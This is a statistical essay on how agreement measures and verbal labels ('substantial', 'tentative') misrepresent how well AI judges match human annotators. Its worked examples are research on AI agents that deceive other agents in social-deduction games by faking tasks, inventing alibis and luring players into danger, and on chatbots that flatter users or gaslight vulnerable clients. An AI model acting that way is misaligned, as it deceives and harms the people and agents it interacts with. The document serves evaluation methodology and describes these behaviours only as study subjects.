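The choice of convention also changes the label in AI evaluation. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studied deception in a game where four AI agents choose among four rooms and only one knows which room is deadly. Three people sorted that agent's behaviour in 24 games into categories such as disclosing the danger or luring another player into it. Their alpha was 0.71, which the paper calls "tentative" under Krippendorff's thresholds. EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots by Huang and colleagues, described a kappa of 0.71 as "substantial".

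The two figures measure agreement between different raters. The alpha compares the human annotators with one another, while the kappa compares an AI judge with humans. Both papers also report the other comparison:

| | Casey and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 24 games | 90 chatbot responses |
| Possible labels | Eight categories | Yes or no |
| Humans with one another | Alpha 0.71 ("tentative") | Kappa 0.76 |
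| AI system with humans | Kappas 0.67, 0.78 and 0.95 | Kappa 0.71 ("substantial") |

The AI system in *Four Bridges* uses three AI judges to label each message and fixed rules to turn the labels into a category. Its kappas with the three annotators average 0.80, higher than the 0.71 in *EUDAIMONIA*. A reader who saw only the labels, "tentative" for *Four Bridges* and "substantial" for *EUDAIMONIA*, would probably guess the opposite. The tasks and samples differ too much for this comparison to show that one system is better, and Casey and colleagues caution that 24 games leave a wide margin of error.

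The two words come from different conventions, not from the difference between alpha and kappa. Either result would be "tentative" under Krippendorff's thresholds and "substantial" under Landis and Koch's.

Whether a change in kappa looks important can depend on the scale. For a second check, Huang and colleagues took 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, and had six people label them in pairs. The judge's kappa with the humans fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Both values are "substantial" on the Landis–Koch scale, but 0.65 is below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions.

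The results for individual behaviours were much more informative than either label. The judge's kappa was 0.95 for invented personal details, such as a chatbot claiming to have hobbies, but 0.44 for flattery and 0.42 for deferring to a user who is wrong. Two humans reached 0.76 on flattery, so people could apply that rule fairly consistently, but the judge could not match them. Anyone comparing how much chatbots flatter their users needs the 0.44, which can't be inferred from the pooled label of "substantial".

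### The case for and against verbal labels

Vanbelle and colleagues support each of their three objections to the labels with an example. Fixed labels ignore context, since an agreement of 0.70 might be enough for measuring the heart rates of recreational runners but probably not for medical care. The labels can also mislead when applied to statistics other than kappa. In the example, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rates as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45, which is "moderate", but the agreement on abnormal recordings, calculated in the same way as F1, is 0.66, which would be "substantial" in the table. Finally, the labels ignore uncertainty, so an estimate of 0.71 gets the same label whether its confidence interval starts at 0.69 or at 0.49.

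A defender of the labels can answer some of these objections. Most readers of a paper about chatbots have no feel for kappa, and a familiar word helps them see roughly whether 0.71 is near the top or the bottom of the scale. Landis and Koch wanted a consistent vocabulary for the same reason. The objection about context is also weaker when a field has a settled standard for one kind of task. Researchers who use the same word for the same range can at least compare their results quickly, and readers will notice if a paper calls a kappa of 0.30 "strong".

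That benefit depends on everyone using the same scale. "Good" starts at 0.40 on the DSM-5 scale and at 0.61 on Altman's. In the DSM-III trial, Spitzer and his colleagues reserved "good agreement" for kappas above 0.7. Readers who do not know which scale an author used may learn more from the kappa than from the label.

The better argument for a scale is that it can limit an author's discretion. Researchers who set a minimum before they see the results cannot lower it when the results disappoint them. The study of lying AI agents set such a minimum, a kappa of 0.70, so a judge with a kappa of 0.69 would have failed regardless of how its developers labeled that level of agreement.

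This protection disappears if researchers choose the scale after calculating the statistic. With a kappa of 0.50, they could cite the DSM-5 trials for "good", Landis and Koch for "moderate" or McHugh for "weak". Under Krippendorff's threshold, they would discard the data. Each choice has a respectable citation, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the researchers picked the scale because it suited them. Nothing suggests that this happened in either of the papers with a result of 0.71, but the label in each paper doesn't rule it out. A dated plan that names the statistic, the raters and the minimum value would rule it out.

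The DSM-5 organisers only partly pass this test. They published their boundaries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 a year before the full results, so they could not easily have moved a diagnosis from one range to another. An editorial in the same journal, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, also credits the trials with a "pre-established statistical plan". But the words for the ranges changed between the first publication and the full results. The range from 0.2 to 0.4 went from "acceptable" to the harsher "questionable". The range from 0.4 to 0.6 went from "a realistic goal" to "good", and it contained nine of the 14 diagnoses behind the claim of "good to very good reliability".

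The ranges also had no fixed consequence, so a "questionable" kappa did not commit the organisers to rewriting or dropping a diagnosis. Regier and colleagues wrote that decisions about which diagnoses to include rested on a wide range of research and clinical evidence, including the field trials. That is a sensible way to revise a diagnostic manual. In the study of lying agents, by contrast, the researchers could not use a judge that fell short of the 0.70 rule.

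## Weighted F1 in a 2026 study of deceptive game-playing agents

Landis and Koch wrote their labels for kappa, and the competing scales also describe kappa or closely related coefficients. Researchers who check an AI judge often report F1 alongside kappa or instead of it. Good scores on both statistics fall in the same part of the range from 0 to 1, so readers can easily apply the labels to both. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports both statistics in a study of AI agents that deceive one another in a game.

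### How the study counted deceptive acts

Ahn and colleagues built a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft. Eight AI agents play, and two are secretly imposters who try to kill the other six without witnesses. The crewmates complete small tasks, and when someone reports a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote on whom to eject.

Two of the authors, the main developers of the game, separately read the logs of 48 games in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini controlled all the players. They marked each deceptive act by an imposter, without a shared list of categories. One ended up with 23 kinds of act, such as pretending to do a task, checking for witnesses before a kill, or inventing an alibi. The other split three of these into finer kinds and had one extra kind, which the authors left out of the final list of 23.

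A third annotator, a PhD student from outside the author team who had not seen the list, went through five of the games and came up with 16 categories. Eight of the 23 kinds on the list matched one of these directly, 11 matched partly or as part of a broader category, and four had no match. This is some evidence that the list reflects more than its developers' view of the game, although five games is a small sample.

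The judge is Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It reads each game once for actions and once for what the imposters say in meetings and votes. For each act, it records the type, the player, the game step and a supporting quotation. The logs include a private line where the agent explains its action, for example "I will fake a mission to blend in and avoid suspicion". Intent is much easier to identify from such a line than from movement alone.

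In most of the studies described so far, raters labelled a fixed set of items. Here they also had to decide where an act occurred, so Ahn and colleagues needed a rule for when two marks refer to the same act. They used a different rule for each statistic:

- For F1, they took all the marks for one imposter and one kind of act, and paired each mark from one annotator with the nearest available mark from the other. Paired marks count as joint positives, and unpaired marks lower the score. They then combined the counts for the 23 kinds into micro and weighted F1.
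- For kappa, they divided the game into a grid with one yes-or-no cell for each step and each kind of act. Two marks match only if they are in the same cell.

The difference can be large. Suppose a human marks an imposter as faking a task at steps 5, 20 and 40 of a 100-step game, and the judge marks it at steps 6, 31 and 60. Nearest-step pairing with no limit on distance gives three matches and an F1 of 1. Ahn and colleagues do not mention a limit. The grid gives no matches and a kappa of −0.03 for that kind of act.

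Ahn and colleagues calculated every statistic separately for each imposter and then averaged the results:

| | Micro F1 | Weighted F1 | Kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.805 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.803 |
| Human and judge | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.713 |
| Difference | 0.022 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The human–human figures may be based on fewer games than the others. Ahn and colleagues present them as results for all 48 games, but also write that the second annotator's labels are available for only ten.

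### Which figure the authors called "substantial"

Ahn and colleagues apply a Landis–Koch label to one figure, placing the human–human kappa of 0.792 in the "substantial" range. They list the four differences in the table and write that these put the judge "within the same agreement band" as the humans. From this they conclude that the judge comes close enough to human agreement to serve as a "scalable substitute for human annotation".

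The claim about the band is correct for kappa, since 0.709 and 0.792 are both between 0.61 and 0.80, but it would be wrong for weighted F1. Under the same table, the human–human F1 of 0.864 would be "almost perfect" and the judge's 0.792 would be "substantial". Even for kappa, sharing a band is weak evidence of similar performance, because a judge with a kappa of 0.61 would share it too. The difference of 0.083 between the two kappas is more informative.

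The main text also makes the judge look closer to the humans than it is. In the paragraph on validation, Ahn and colleagues give a human–human kappa of 0.792 next to a human–judge weighted F1 of 0.792. These are different measures, and the match is a coincidence. The judge's kappa is lower, at 0.709, and the humans' weighted F1 is higher, at 0.864. The introduction reports the judge's kappa, but the humans' weighted F1 appears only in the appendix.

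Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025), in *Underperformance or Pluralism*, describe the same problem in research on moral values. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.55 at detecting moral values in text, while the human annotators had a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, of 0.36. These two figures don't show whether GPT-4 did as well as a person. When Bulla and colleagues scored both with the same chance-corrected version of F1, GPT-4 had 0.48 and the humans 0.43.

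F1, like some other measures for structured annotation, has no established verbal scale. James attributes this to how heavily their values depend on the task, on how finely annotators divide the material, and on how much credit partial matches receive. He considers relative comparisons more informative than absolute ones. In the deception study, the relevant comparison is between the judge's 0.792 and the humans' 0.864 under the same matching rule.

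An F1 score would usually get a more favorable Landis and Koch label than a kappa calculated from the same data. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, compared a language model's labels with existing human labels for 3,047 turns in conversations about charitable donations. They found a kappa of 0.507 and a macro F1 of 0.703, and called only the kappa "moderate". On the same scale, the F1 would be "substantial". *Pothen* (2026), which tests whether AI models can tell where a cultural object comes from, reports an F1 of 88.19% and a kappa of 0.787 for its judge. That F1 would be "almost perfect", although the kappa is only "substantial".

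### Why weighted F1 does not correct for chance

The clearest case is the ordinary one, in which each rater gives each item exactly one label. Let n be the number of items. For each label k, let rₖ be the number of times the reference rater uses it, jₖ the number of times the judge uses it, and aₖ the number of items to which both give it. The F1 for that label is 2aₖ / (rₖ + jₖ), and its weight is rₖ / n. Weighted F1 is therefore

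weighted F1 = Σ (rₖ / n) × 2aₖ / (rₖ + jₖ)

If the judge uses each label as often as the reference does, then jₖ = rₖ. The F1 for each label becomes aₖ / rₖ, and multiplying by the weight leaves aₖ / n. These terms add up to the observed agreement, which is the number of matches divided by the number of items. Unlike kappa, weighted F1 does not correct this figure for chance.

When the totals differ, weighted F1 no longer equals observed agreement, because each match counts for 2rₖ / (rₖ + jₖ) instead of 1. This weight is more than 1 for labels that the judge uses less often than the reference, and less than 1 for labels that it uses more often. It does not correct for chance agreement.

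Suppose a reference labels 90% of answers safe and 10% unsafe, and a judge assigns the same number of each label in random order. On average, the judge matches the reference on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the items. Its weighted F1 is also about 0.82 because its label totals equal those of the reference, but its kappa is about 0.

### A judge that always answers "safe"

A judge can score slightly higher than this by giving every answer the more common label. Suppose a human calls 90 of 100 chatbot answers safe and 10 unsafe, and the judge calls all 100 safe. The F1 for "safe" is (2 × 90) / (90 + 100) = 0.947. The F1 for "unsafe" is 0 because the judge never finds an unsafe answer. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.947 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.853.

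Observed agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Kappa has problems when one label is this common, but here it correctly shows that the judge does no better than chance. Macro F1 is also low, at 0.474, because it gives the missed class the same weight as the common one.

The same calculation works for any share q of the majority label. The F1 for that label is 2q / (1 + q), all the other labels have an F1 of 0, and the weight is q:

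weighted F1 = 2q² / (1 + q)

| Share of the majority label | Weighted F1: always the majority label | Weighted F1: right proportions, random order | Kappa for either judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.711 | 0.680 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.926 | 0.905 | 0 |

The values in the third column are calculated for two labels. These values and the corresponding kappas are averages over many random orders. The formula for the second column works for any number of labels.

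A judge that always gives the majority label gets a weighted F1 of 0.61, the start of "substantial", when that label covers about 73% of the items, and 0.81, the start of "almost perfect", when it covers about 87%. Safety evaluations often have a mix like this because most answers from a well-trained chatbot are harmless. A weighted F1 of 0.85 could therefore come from a useful judge or from one that never flags anything, and the reader needs the label totals or the confusion matrix to tell which.

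*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) also warns that F1 can be high when reliability is only moderate if the classes are very unbalanced. It adds that F1 can be low on an ordered scale even when two raters mostly agree, because F1 treats a near miss as a complete miss. When the researchers compared one expert with crowd workers on one aspect of empathy, F1 for the full scale was 0.164. After they split the scale into two classes, F1 averaged 0.684 and ranged from 0.45 to 0.947, depending on where they put the split.

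### The choice of reference rater

Unlike kappa, weighted F1 can change when the two raters swap roles, because its weights come from the reference rater's labels. This matters when the raters use the labels at different rates, as they did for the 149 Winnipeg patients in the 1977 multiple sclerosis example.

| Diagnosis | F1 | Patients, New Orleans neurologist | Patients, Winnipeg neurologist |
|---|---|---|---|
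| Certain | 0.594 | 44 | 84 |
| Probable | 0.262 | 47 | 37 |
| Possible | 0.217 | 35 | 11 |
| Doubtful | 0.500 | 23 | 17 |
| Weighted F1 | | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The F1 for each diagnosis is the same whichever neurologist is the reference, but the weighted F1 is not. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed almost twice as many cases as "certain", the class on which the two agreed best. Treating him as the reference gives that class more weight and raises the weighted F1 from 0.39 to 0.47, which would change the Landis–Koch label from "fair" to "moderate". Kappa is 0.208 either way.

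The two weighted F1 scores average 0.43, which is also the observed agreement. The average equals the observed agreement in any table with one label per item. Adding the two versions gives each label's F1 a combined weight of (rₖ + jₖ) / n, which cancels the F1's denominator and leaves 2aₖ / n. Half the sum of these terms over all labels is the observed agreement. So if one version is above the observed agreement, the other is below it by the same amount.

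Human labels are the natural reference for scoring an AI judge, but there is often no reason to prefer one human rater's labels over another's. A weighted F1 between two humans is therefore an awkward baseline unless the researchers say which rater served as the reference or report the score with each rater as the reference.

### The case for F1 when nobody can count the negatives

A strong argument for F1 is that, unlike kappa, it does not require the number of items that both raters left unmarked. In some tasks this number does not exist. *A Review of Datasets for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (Chebolu, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of annotators marking the phrases in a restaurant review that express an opinion. Phrases can start and end anywhere, so there is no fixed list of unmarked phrases to count. The review recommends F1 for such tasks, following a 2005 paper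 by George Hripcsak and Adam Rothschild.

Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed out that the choice matters less than it seems, because kappa approaches F1 as the number of joint negatives grows. Let a be the number of joint positives, b and c the numbers that only one or the other rater marked, and d the number of joint negatives. Multiplying out the definition of kappa gives

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

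Dividing the top and bottom by d gives

κ = (2a − 2bc/d) / [(a + b)(1 + b/d) + (a + c)(1 + c/d)]

If a, b and c stay fixed while d grows, every fraction with d in the denominator shrinks towards 0, and the expression approaches 2a / (2a + b + c), the F1 for the positive class.

In an example from *F-measure* (Evans, 2025), two raters both mark 227 items positive, and each marks some that the other does not (31 and 50), giving an F1 of 0.849. Kappa is only 0.675 with the example's 192 joint negatives, but it would rise toward F1 if there were more, reaching 0.810 with 1,000 and 0.845 with 10,000.

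The reason is that rare marks seldom coincide by accident. If both raters mark the same share p of all the possible places, they disagree on a share 2p(1 − F1) of them, while chance predicts 2p(1 − p). Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the two, which simplifies to

κ = (F1 − p) / (1 − p)

If two unrelated raters each mark a share p of the items, their F1 will be about p. Kappa subtracts this chance level, which is almost nothing when p is close to 0. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) suggests that F1 should be about 0.5 when raters neither agree nor disagree, and rescales F1 from that baseline. The baseline is right only when both raters mark half the items. In simulations by Bulla and colleagues, annotators who hardly agreed had an F1 of about 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 when positives made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the data, respectively.

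In *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017) used the limit as a statistic for radiology. Two radiologists examined full-body scans of 84 children and listed every lesion they saw. They agreed on 173 lesions, and another 76 appeared on only one list, so F1 is 346 / 422 = 0.820. To calculate an ordinary kappa, the researchers had to assume how many places in each child could have a lesion. With 17 places per child, kappa was 0.789, and with 95 it was 0.815.

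Carpentier and colleagues regard 0.8 as very good on their statistic, in line with guidelines for kappa. In this setting, F1 and kappa are nearly equal, so it is reasonable to describe F1 with a word made for kappa. They also note that their statistic is an upper bound on chance-corrected agreement and is unsuitable when raters look for only a few possible findings, such as a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray after a particular procedure. A judge that labels each chatbot answer safe or unsafe is a similar case, because the answers it doesn't flag can be counted as negatives.

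### How far this argument covers the deception study

Deceptive acts in a game log are much more like lesions on a scan than like safe and unsafe answers. A judge that marked nothing would have an F1 of 0, so a judge can't score well by always giving the common answer. Positives are also rare. The first annotator marked an average of 63 acts per game, or about 32 per imposter. Five test games with Qwen3.6-27B as the players averaged 71 steps, which would make a grid of 71 × 23 = 1,633 cells per imposter. At that length, about 2% of the cells would be positive.

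With p at 2%, the judge's micro F1 of 0.783 should correspond to a kappa of about 0.78, but the reported kappa is 0.709. Chance could explain the whole difference only if p were about 25%, which would require each imposter to commit about six different kinds of deception at every step. The better explanation is that F1 accepts a mark at a nearby step and kappa does not.

The two humans do not show the same gap. Their micro F1 of 0.805 should correspond to a kappa of about 0.80, and the reported kappa is 0.792. So they usually marked an act at the same step, while the judge more often marked the same kind of act at a different step. Some of those pairs will be the same event marked at the wrong time, and others will be separate events that the pairing rule happened to join. Neither F1 nor kappa can be used to tell these cases apart. Pairs of separate events weaken the argument for F1, which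 assumes that accidental matches are rare, because such matches become more common when a mark can match any nearby mark of the same kind.

The exact step is unimportant for most of the study's results, because Ahn and colleagues mainly count how often each kind of act occurs in a game and relate the counts to who wins. A pairing rule that allows small timing differences suits that purpose better than the grid, which penalizes a mark that is one step late as much as one that is completely wrong. The F1 scores are therefore a sensible part of the validation, and arguably the more relevant one.

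The limit concerns a single table of positives and negatives, so it applies most directly to micro F1. Weighted F1 averages 23 such tables, so at best it approximates an average of 23 kappas, weighted toward frequent acts. In the first experiment's 192 games, three kinds of act (faking tasks, stalking a victim and accusing someone else) made up half of the acts the judge marked, while the seven rarest kinds together made up less than 2%. If the human labels had a similar mix, a judge that missed all seven would lose less than 0.02 of weighted F1.

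Ahn and colleagues tested four other judges, and the results show that weighted F1 and kappa are only loosely related, even on this task. The second set of logs comes from two games in which Qwen3.6-27B controlled the players.

| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini games: weighted F1 | Kappa | Qwen games: weighted F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.623 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.758 | 0.661 |
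| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.552 | 0.793 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.547 | 0.631 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.786 | 0.609 | 0.699 | 0.315 |
| Second human | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.873 | 0.827 |

Qwen3.6-27B on the first set and GLM-5.2 on the second both have a weighted F1 of 0.79, but their kappas are 0.709 and 0.469. On the GPT-4.1-mini games, GPT-5.4 nearly matches Qwen3.6-27B on weighted F1, but its kappa is 0.10 lower. Someone choosing a judge by weighted F1 would have picked GLM-5.2 for the Qwen games, where its kappa is only the third highest.

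The table also weakens the conclusion that the judge can replace human annotators. On the Qwen games, the chosen judge's kappa falls to 0.623 while the humans' rises to 0.827, so the difference grows from 0.08 to 0.20 and the two kappas are no longer in the same Landis–Koch band. Ahn and colleagues use these results to show that the judge does not favour logs from its own model. They suggest that the Qwen games are simply harder for AI judges, since all five had lower kappas on them. That is probably right, although two games are very little evidence. But half of the 192 games in the first experiment had Qwen players, and the judge was less reliable on the two Qwen games that humans checked.

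The second experiment goes further from the validation sample, because the judge labelled 576 games in which six other models played the imposters, and none of those six appears in either set of validation games. The three most successful models faked tasks 12.64 times per game, compared with 1.91 times for the three least successful. This is the study's largest difference, and it would probably remain even if the judge made many errors. The finding that successful models make fewer appeals to their own honesty is much more vulnerable to error. The difference is only 0.05 such acts per game against 0.17, and these appeals are one of the seven rarest kinds of act, on which the judge could fail completely with almost no effect on its weighted F1.

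## A mental health benchmark with high agreement and low kappa

When one label dominates a sample, a judge can match most of the human labels and still have a low kappa. For example, the AI judge in *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) agreed with human experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of items, but its kappas were only 0.327 to 0.387.

MHSafeEval tests whether chatbots acting as counselors harm vulnerable people. A language model plays the client and tries to draw the chatbot into one of 28 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as gaslighting or encouraging dependence. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates the chatbot's replies from 1 ("completely safe") to 5 ("severe harm"). Any rating of 2 or more counts as harmful, although the scale describes a 2 as "minimal concern". If the judge finds no harm, the simulated client changes its approach and tries again, up to five times. Lee and colleagues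 report harm in 91% to nearly 100% of conversations, depending on the chatbot.

Some of these harms are subtle. In one example, a client says coworkers are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The counselor sympathises, then gently suggests there may be other explanations. The counselor's reply rates a 2 for gaslighting, but many people would consider it ordinary advice.

### "Strong alignment" and "fair agreement"

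To validate the judge, two experts independently labelled 100 dialogues as harmful or not, without seeing the judge's ratings. Lee and colleagues left out items on which an expert gave a neutral answer.

| Human reference | Items | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91 | 86.8% | 0.327 | 93.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Annotator B | 90 | 80.0% | 0.387 | 81.8% | 94.0% | 87.5% |
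| Both annotators | 86 | 77.9% | 0.342 | 78.7% | 95.2% | 86.1% |

Lee and colleagues describe the third reference as the items that both annotators called harmful. If it contained only those items, precision would always be 100%, so the reported 78.7% implies that they kept the other items and treated them as not harmful.

In one sentence, the paper describes these results as both "strong alignment" and "fair agreement". "Fair agreement" is the correct Landis–Koch label for all three kappas. To support "strong alignment", Lee and colleagues cite figures of 91.5% to 95.2%, which are the judge's recall. They conclude that the judge reliably detects harmful replies, but a judge that called every reply harmful would have a recall of 100%.

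The percentages and item totals are enough to work out the underlying counts:

| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Both annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and judge: harmful | 75 | 63 | 59 |
| Human: harmful, judge: not harmful | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Human: not harmful, judge: harmful | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Human and judge: not harmful | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Agreement if the judge always answered "harmful" | 90.1% | 74.4% | 72.1% |

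Annotator A labelled only nine replies as not harmful, and the judge labelled five of them as harmful. It also labelled as harmful 14 of the 23 replies that annotator B considered not harmful, and 16 of the 24 in the combined reference. The judge therefore flagged more than half of the safe replies under each set of labels. Lee and colleagues mention "a modest number of false positives", but the number is modest because the sample contains few safe replies.

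A judge that always answered "harmful" would agree with annotator A more often than GPT-4o-mini did and would also have a higher F1, at 94.8%. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with each of the other two references is about six percentage points higher than this constant judge's would be.

### Three labels for one set of ratings

A simpler table of 100 items has a similar mix:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful | Total |
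|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Human: not harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90% of the items. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Statisticians have proposed other coefficients for samples like this. One is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which sets chance agreement at one half for two labels, however often the raters use each label. Here, PABAK is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that PABAK equals twice the observed agreement minus one. It therefore adds no information to the observed agreement, which they consider easier to interpret.

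Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. Its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of items given one of the two labels, averaged across the two raters. Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some items and that a very uneven split between the labels is a sign of little guessing. With π at 0.9 and observed agreement at 0.90, chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

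On the Landis–Koch scale, these values would be "moderate" for kappa, "substantial" for PABAK and "almost perfect" for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1.

The three coefficients differ only in what they divide the disagreement by. Let d be the share of items on which the raters disagree, and let q be 2π(1 − π). If both raters use each label equally often, then

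κ = 1 − d / q

PABAK = 1 − d / 0.5

AC1 = 1 − d / (1 − q)

As one label becomes more common, q shrinks, so the same amount of disagreement lowers kappa more and AC1 less. Throughout the next table, disagreement stays at 10 of 100 items, five in each direction.

| Both "harmful" | Both "not harmful" | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
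| 65 | 25 | 90% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

### Is the low kappa a paradox?

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox in 1990. To see why, suppose two raters each independently label 95% of harmful replies and 95% of safe replies correctly. They agree on 90.5% of items whatever the proportion of harmful replies, but their kappa depends heavily on that proportion, even though their skill stays the same.

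| Replies that are truly harmful | Agreement | Kappa | Chance that the second rater repeats a "not harmful" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 66% |
| 99% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 19% |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots curves of this kind for several levels of skill and finds that the problem becomes evident once prevalence exceeds 60%. AC1 stays close to the observed agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the underlying objection that two experts may call most cases positive because they correctly recognise that most are, but they get no credit for this under kappa. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement also assumes that raters guess on every case, which experts do not do.

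The biostatistician Werner Vach and others reply that kappa should be low when a sample has very few safe replies, because such a sample contains little evidence that the raters can recognise one. The last column of the table supports them. When 99% of replies are harmful, the raters are as skilled as before, but their "not harmful" labels are much less trustworthy. Most of those labels are mistakes, and a second rater would repeat only about one in five.

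Vanbelle and colleagues explain the same effect in terms of reliability, which they define as the ability to tell patients apart. If nearly all patients are alike, even small errors are large compared with the differences between them. They recommend reporting each rater's share of positive labels so that readers can see why kappa is low.

AC1 has the opposite weakness and can be high even when raters never agree on one of the two labels. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes such a scenario, in which kappa is negative but AC1 is very close to the observed agreement. The last row of the earlier table is similar, with an AC1 of 0.89 for raters who never agree that a reply is safe. Vanbelle and colleagues also note a more basic criticism, that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement.

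Both sides are right about the arithmetic, so the choice of statistic depends on what the labels are for. Someone who wants to know how often two raters match can use the observed agreement and doesn't need PABAK or AC1. A safety benchmark needs a judge that can tell safe replies from harmful ones, and kappa comes much closer to measuring that ability.

### Why kappa is low in MHSafeEval

The alternative coefficients would make the MHSafeEval judge look considerably better:

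| Human reference | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Annotator B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Both annotators | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judge agrees best with annotator B by kappa, but with annotator A by PABAK and AC1. Annotator A called 90% of the replies harmful, compared with 74% for annotator B, so a judge that labels most replies harmful will match A more often.

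If the human labels are correct, the low kappas come from the judge's failure to recognise safe replies, not from the small number of safe replies in the sample. On a sample that was half harmful and half safe, a judge with the same error rates would have a kappa of 0.36 with annotator A's labels, 0.33 with annotator B's and 0.28 with the combined reference, so balancing the sample would hardly raise kappa. Agreement would fall to between 64% and 68%, because its current high level is due to the uneven sample.

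The human labels may not be correct, though, and the counts suggest that the experts often disagreed with each other. Annotator A labeled nine replies not harmful, and annotator B labeled 23 not harmful. In the combined reference, 24 replies have at least one "not harmful" label, so at most 9 + 23 − 24 = 8 can have two. The experts therefore disagreed on at least 16 of the 86 items, which means their agreement was at most 81% and their kappa at most about 0.41.

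That makes the judge's results look less bad, because its kappas of 0.33 to 0.39 are close to the highest kappa the two experts could have had with each other. The validation table gives no figure for human–human agreement, so a reader who sees only "fair" would probably blame the judge for disagreement that may come partly from the task. Some of the replies counted as the judge's false positives may also be ones the experts should have flagged. Lee and colleagues write that even trained clinicians may overlook subtle harms, and that the annotators at first failed to recognise one kind of blaming.

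The sample is too small to determine which Landis–Koch label applies. The approximate formula for the standard error of kappa gives a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.68 for annotator A, which spans five of the six labels. For annotator B, the interval is 0.13 to 0.64.

Results from a second AI judge are another reason for caution. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate the counselors' replies again to check whether GPT-4o-mini treated OpenAI's chatbots differently, and found no sign that it did. But the two judges gave the same verdict on only about 53% of all 2,955 replies, with a range of 41% to 62% across chatbots. They attribute the remaining disagreement to real differences in how the chatbots behave. Such differences might explain why agreement varies between chatbots, but not why two judges so often reach opposite verdicts on the same reply.

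They also tested each of these figures against 50%, as if that were the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is 50% only if at least one of the judges calls half the replies harmful. PABAK also sets chance agreement at 50%.

### A study that chose PABAK

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used PABAK because their labels were even more lopsided. They studied whether AI agents reason like scientists when carrying out scientific tasks, such as identifying an unknown compound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted records of the agents' work into graphs by labelling each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, then linking related steps. Ríos-García and colleagues concluded from these graphs that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only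 26%.

Three experts checked the graphs for 25 records by reviewing labels and links that Claude had already produced, not by labelling the records themselves, and judged nearly all of them correct. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time, with a mean PABAK of 0.853 and an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues call the agreement "substantial" on the basis of PABAK, and say that kappa was low because "correct" verdicts were so common. On the Landis–Koch scale, 0.853 would be "almost perfect" and 0.067 is "slight".

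The experts did rarely disagree, as their 92.6% agreement shows. Kappa helps show whether they found the same mistakes. Of the 542 labels for individual steps, the first expert rejected about 39 and the second about 4. Their kappa of −0.014 is possible with these totals only if they rejected none of the same labels. The first and third experts overlapped somewhat more, with kappas of 0.197 on steps and 0.233 on links.

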